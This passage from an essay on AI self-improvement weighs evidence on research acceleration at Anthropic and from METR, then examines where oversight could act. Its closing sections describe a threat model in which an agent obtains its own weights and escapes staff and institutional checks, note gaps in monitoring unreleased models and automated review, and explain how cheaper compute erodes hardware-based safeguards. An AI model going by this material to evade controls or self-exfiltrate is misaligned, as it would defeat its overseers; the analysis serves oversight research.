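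Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than its current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model and the later one concerned the direction of the company's research.

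The announcement is therefore a forecast, and Anthropic has not published the expected size or date of the acceleration. But a company that waited for proof would act late, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it did not notice one acceleration until after it had happened.

### Progress on judgement

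On 20 November, METR released new results from its own tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the old tasks had become too easy for the models. Anthropic recounts that in METR's earlier results, the length of task that models could complete rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later, and that Mythos Preview was close to the limit of what METR could measure.

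The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

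A self-improving agent has to design useful tests to know whether its successor is better. The failure is therefore more informative about self-improvement than another programming score would be. It also fits the experiments in which agents rejected good ideas after small trials. Still, a result of zero shows only that models are below the standard, not how far below.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. His measure is the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. The lengths in the AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times those in either company's data.

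The gap is large enough to matter even if the comparison is rough. Real tasks have unclear instructions and depend on other people's work, which benchmarks mostly leave out. But a model can speed up research a great deal without finishing long tasks alone, because staff can divide the work into pieces and fix what goes wrong. Naam's figures are therefore a strong reason to doubt that a lone agent could soon run a months-long project, but a weaker reason to doubt METR's estimate.

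### What this evidence means for the lone agent

Premise 1, that an agent can acquire its developers' skills, gains the most support. Agents at Anthropic write most of the code and run experiments that staff have specified, which is a large part of what developers do. They have not mastered deciding which problems and results matter. Anthropic argues that this may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

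The company data don't bear on premise 2. Anthropic already had the weights, the code and the chips, so nobody there needed an agent to reproduce its own base system. The evidence about copying comes from the Fudan experiments and later tests.

AI models have helped to produce models better than themselves. This supports premise 3 only in a limited form, because people chose the goals and the company supplied the hardware. A process can improve its models even if no agent within it could do so alone, just as a factory can build cars that none of its workers could build alone.

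The important link for premise 4 is from a better model to better research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: higher ability produces more research labour, which produces more total research effort, which produces higher ability. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores brought a large rise in useful labour.

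This is the best evidence so far that more capable models are more useful for improvement work. But it is not a swap test, because the older and newer models worked on different systems, with different amounts of computing power and different staff. Nobody can tell from it how much better the newer model would have done from the same starting point.

Davidson updated strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. If AI labour did double the pace, a shortage of computing power has not yet cancelled the gains, contrary to what some economists expected. But the shortage could begin to matter later, and if Tadepalli is right, extra research compute may have hidden part of it.

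That distinction also limits the support for premise 5. One year of faster progress could be part of a long acceleration, a shift to a higher but steady pace, or a burst that ends when the new training methods stop producing gains. None of the data come from a period when AI worked without people, so they do not show what happens once people stop contributing.

The evidence also doesn't show whether a model would build a successor for its own reasons. Claude improves Anthropic's models because staff ask it to.

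### Where oversight could act

People can observe or slow a company's research process at many points. The company needs large data centres, and it depends on suppliers, investors and hundreds of employees, any of whom might raise an alarm. Outside evaluators can work inside the company, as METR's did, and governments can demand records. If Tadepalli is right that research compute drives much of the acceleration, limiting that compute would slow the loop directly. He sees his result as a reason to prefer such limits.

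Companies use their strongest models for research before anyone outside can test them, so outsiders who see only released products would learn of an acceleration late. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent internal models were included. Monitoring therefore has to cover unreleased models too.

Human review at Anthropic is also under strain. The company expects review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it, and already has an automated Claude reviewer examine every proposed change. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. That makes it a useful extra check but a poor replacement for people, especially if it is a copy of the model that wrote the code and shares its blind spots.

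According to Zinner, Anthropic's policy includes plans to record all critical development activity and use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to them alone. Competition therefore weakens this kind of oversight when it would put a company at the greatest disadvantage, by making it slow down while its rivals continue.

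Most opportunities to intervene with a lone agent come before it starts improving itself. Developers can protect the weights, restrict what agents may do on internal networks, and limit each agent's computing power. Companies that rent out chips can check who their customers are. Once an agent had its own weights and a safe place to run them, there would be no staff to question or office to inspect. Its main remaining weakness would be its need for hardware, since a large training run is hard to hide.

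Cheaper computing will slowly reduce that weakness. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that the cost of running a given AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Byrnes's cheaper kind of AI would remove the same safeguard much sooner, because rules aimed at large data centres would not cover a small group with a few ordinary machines.
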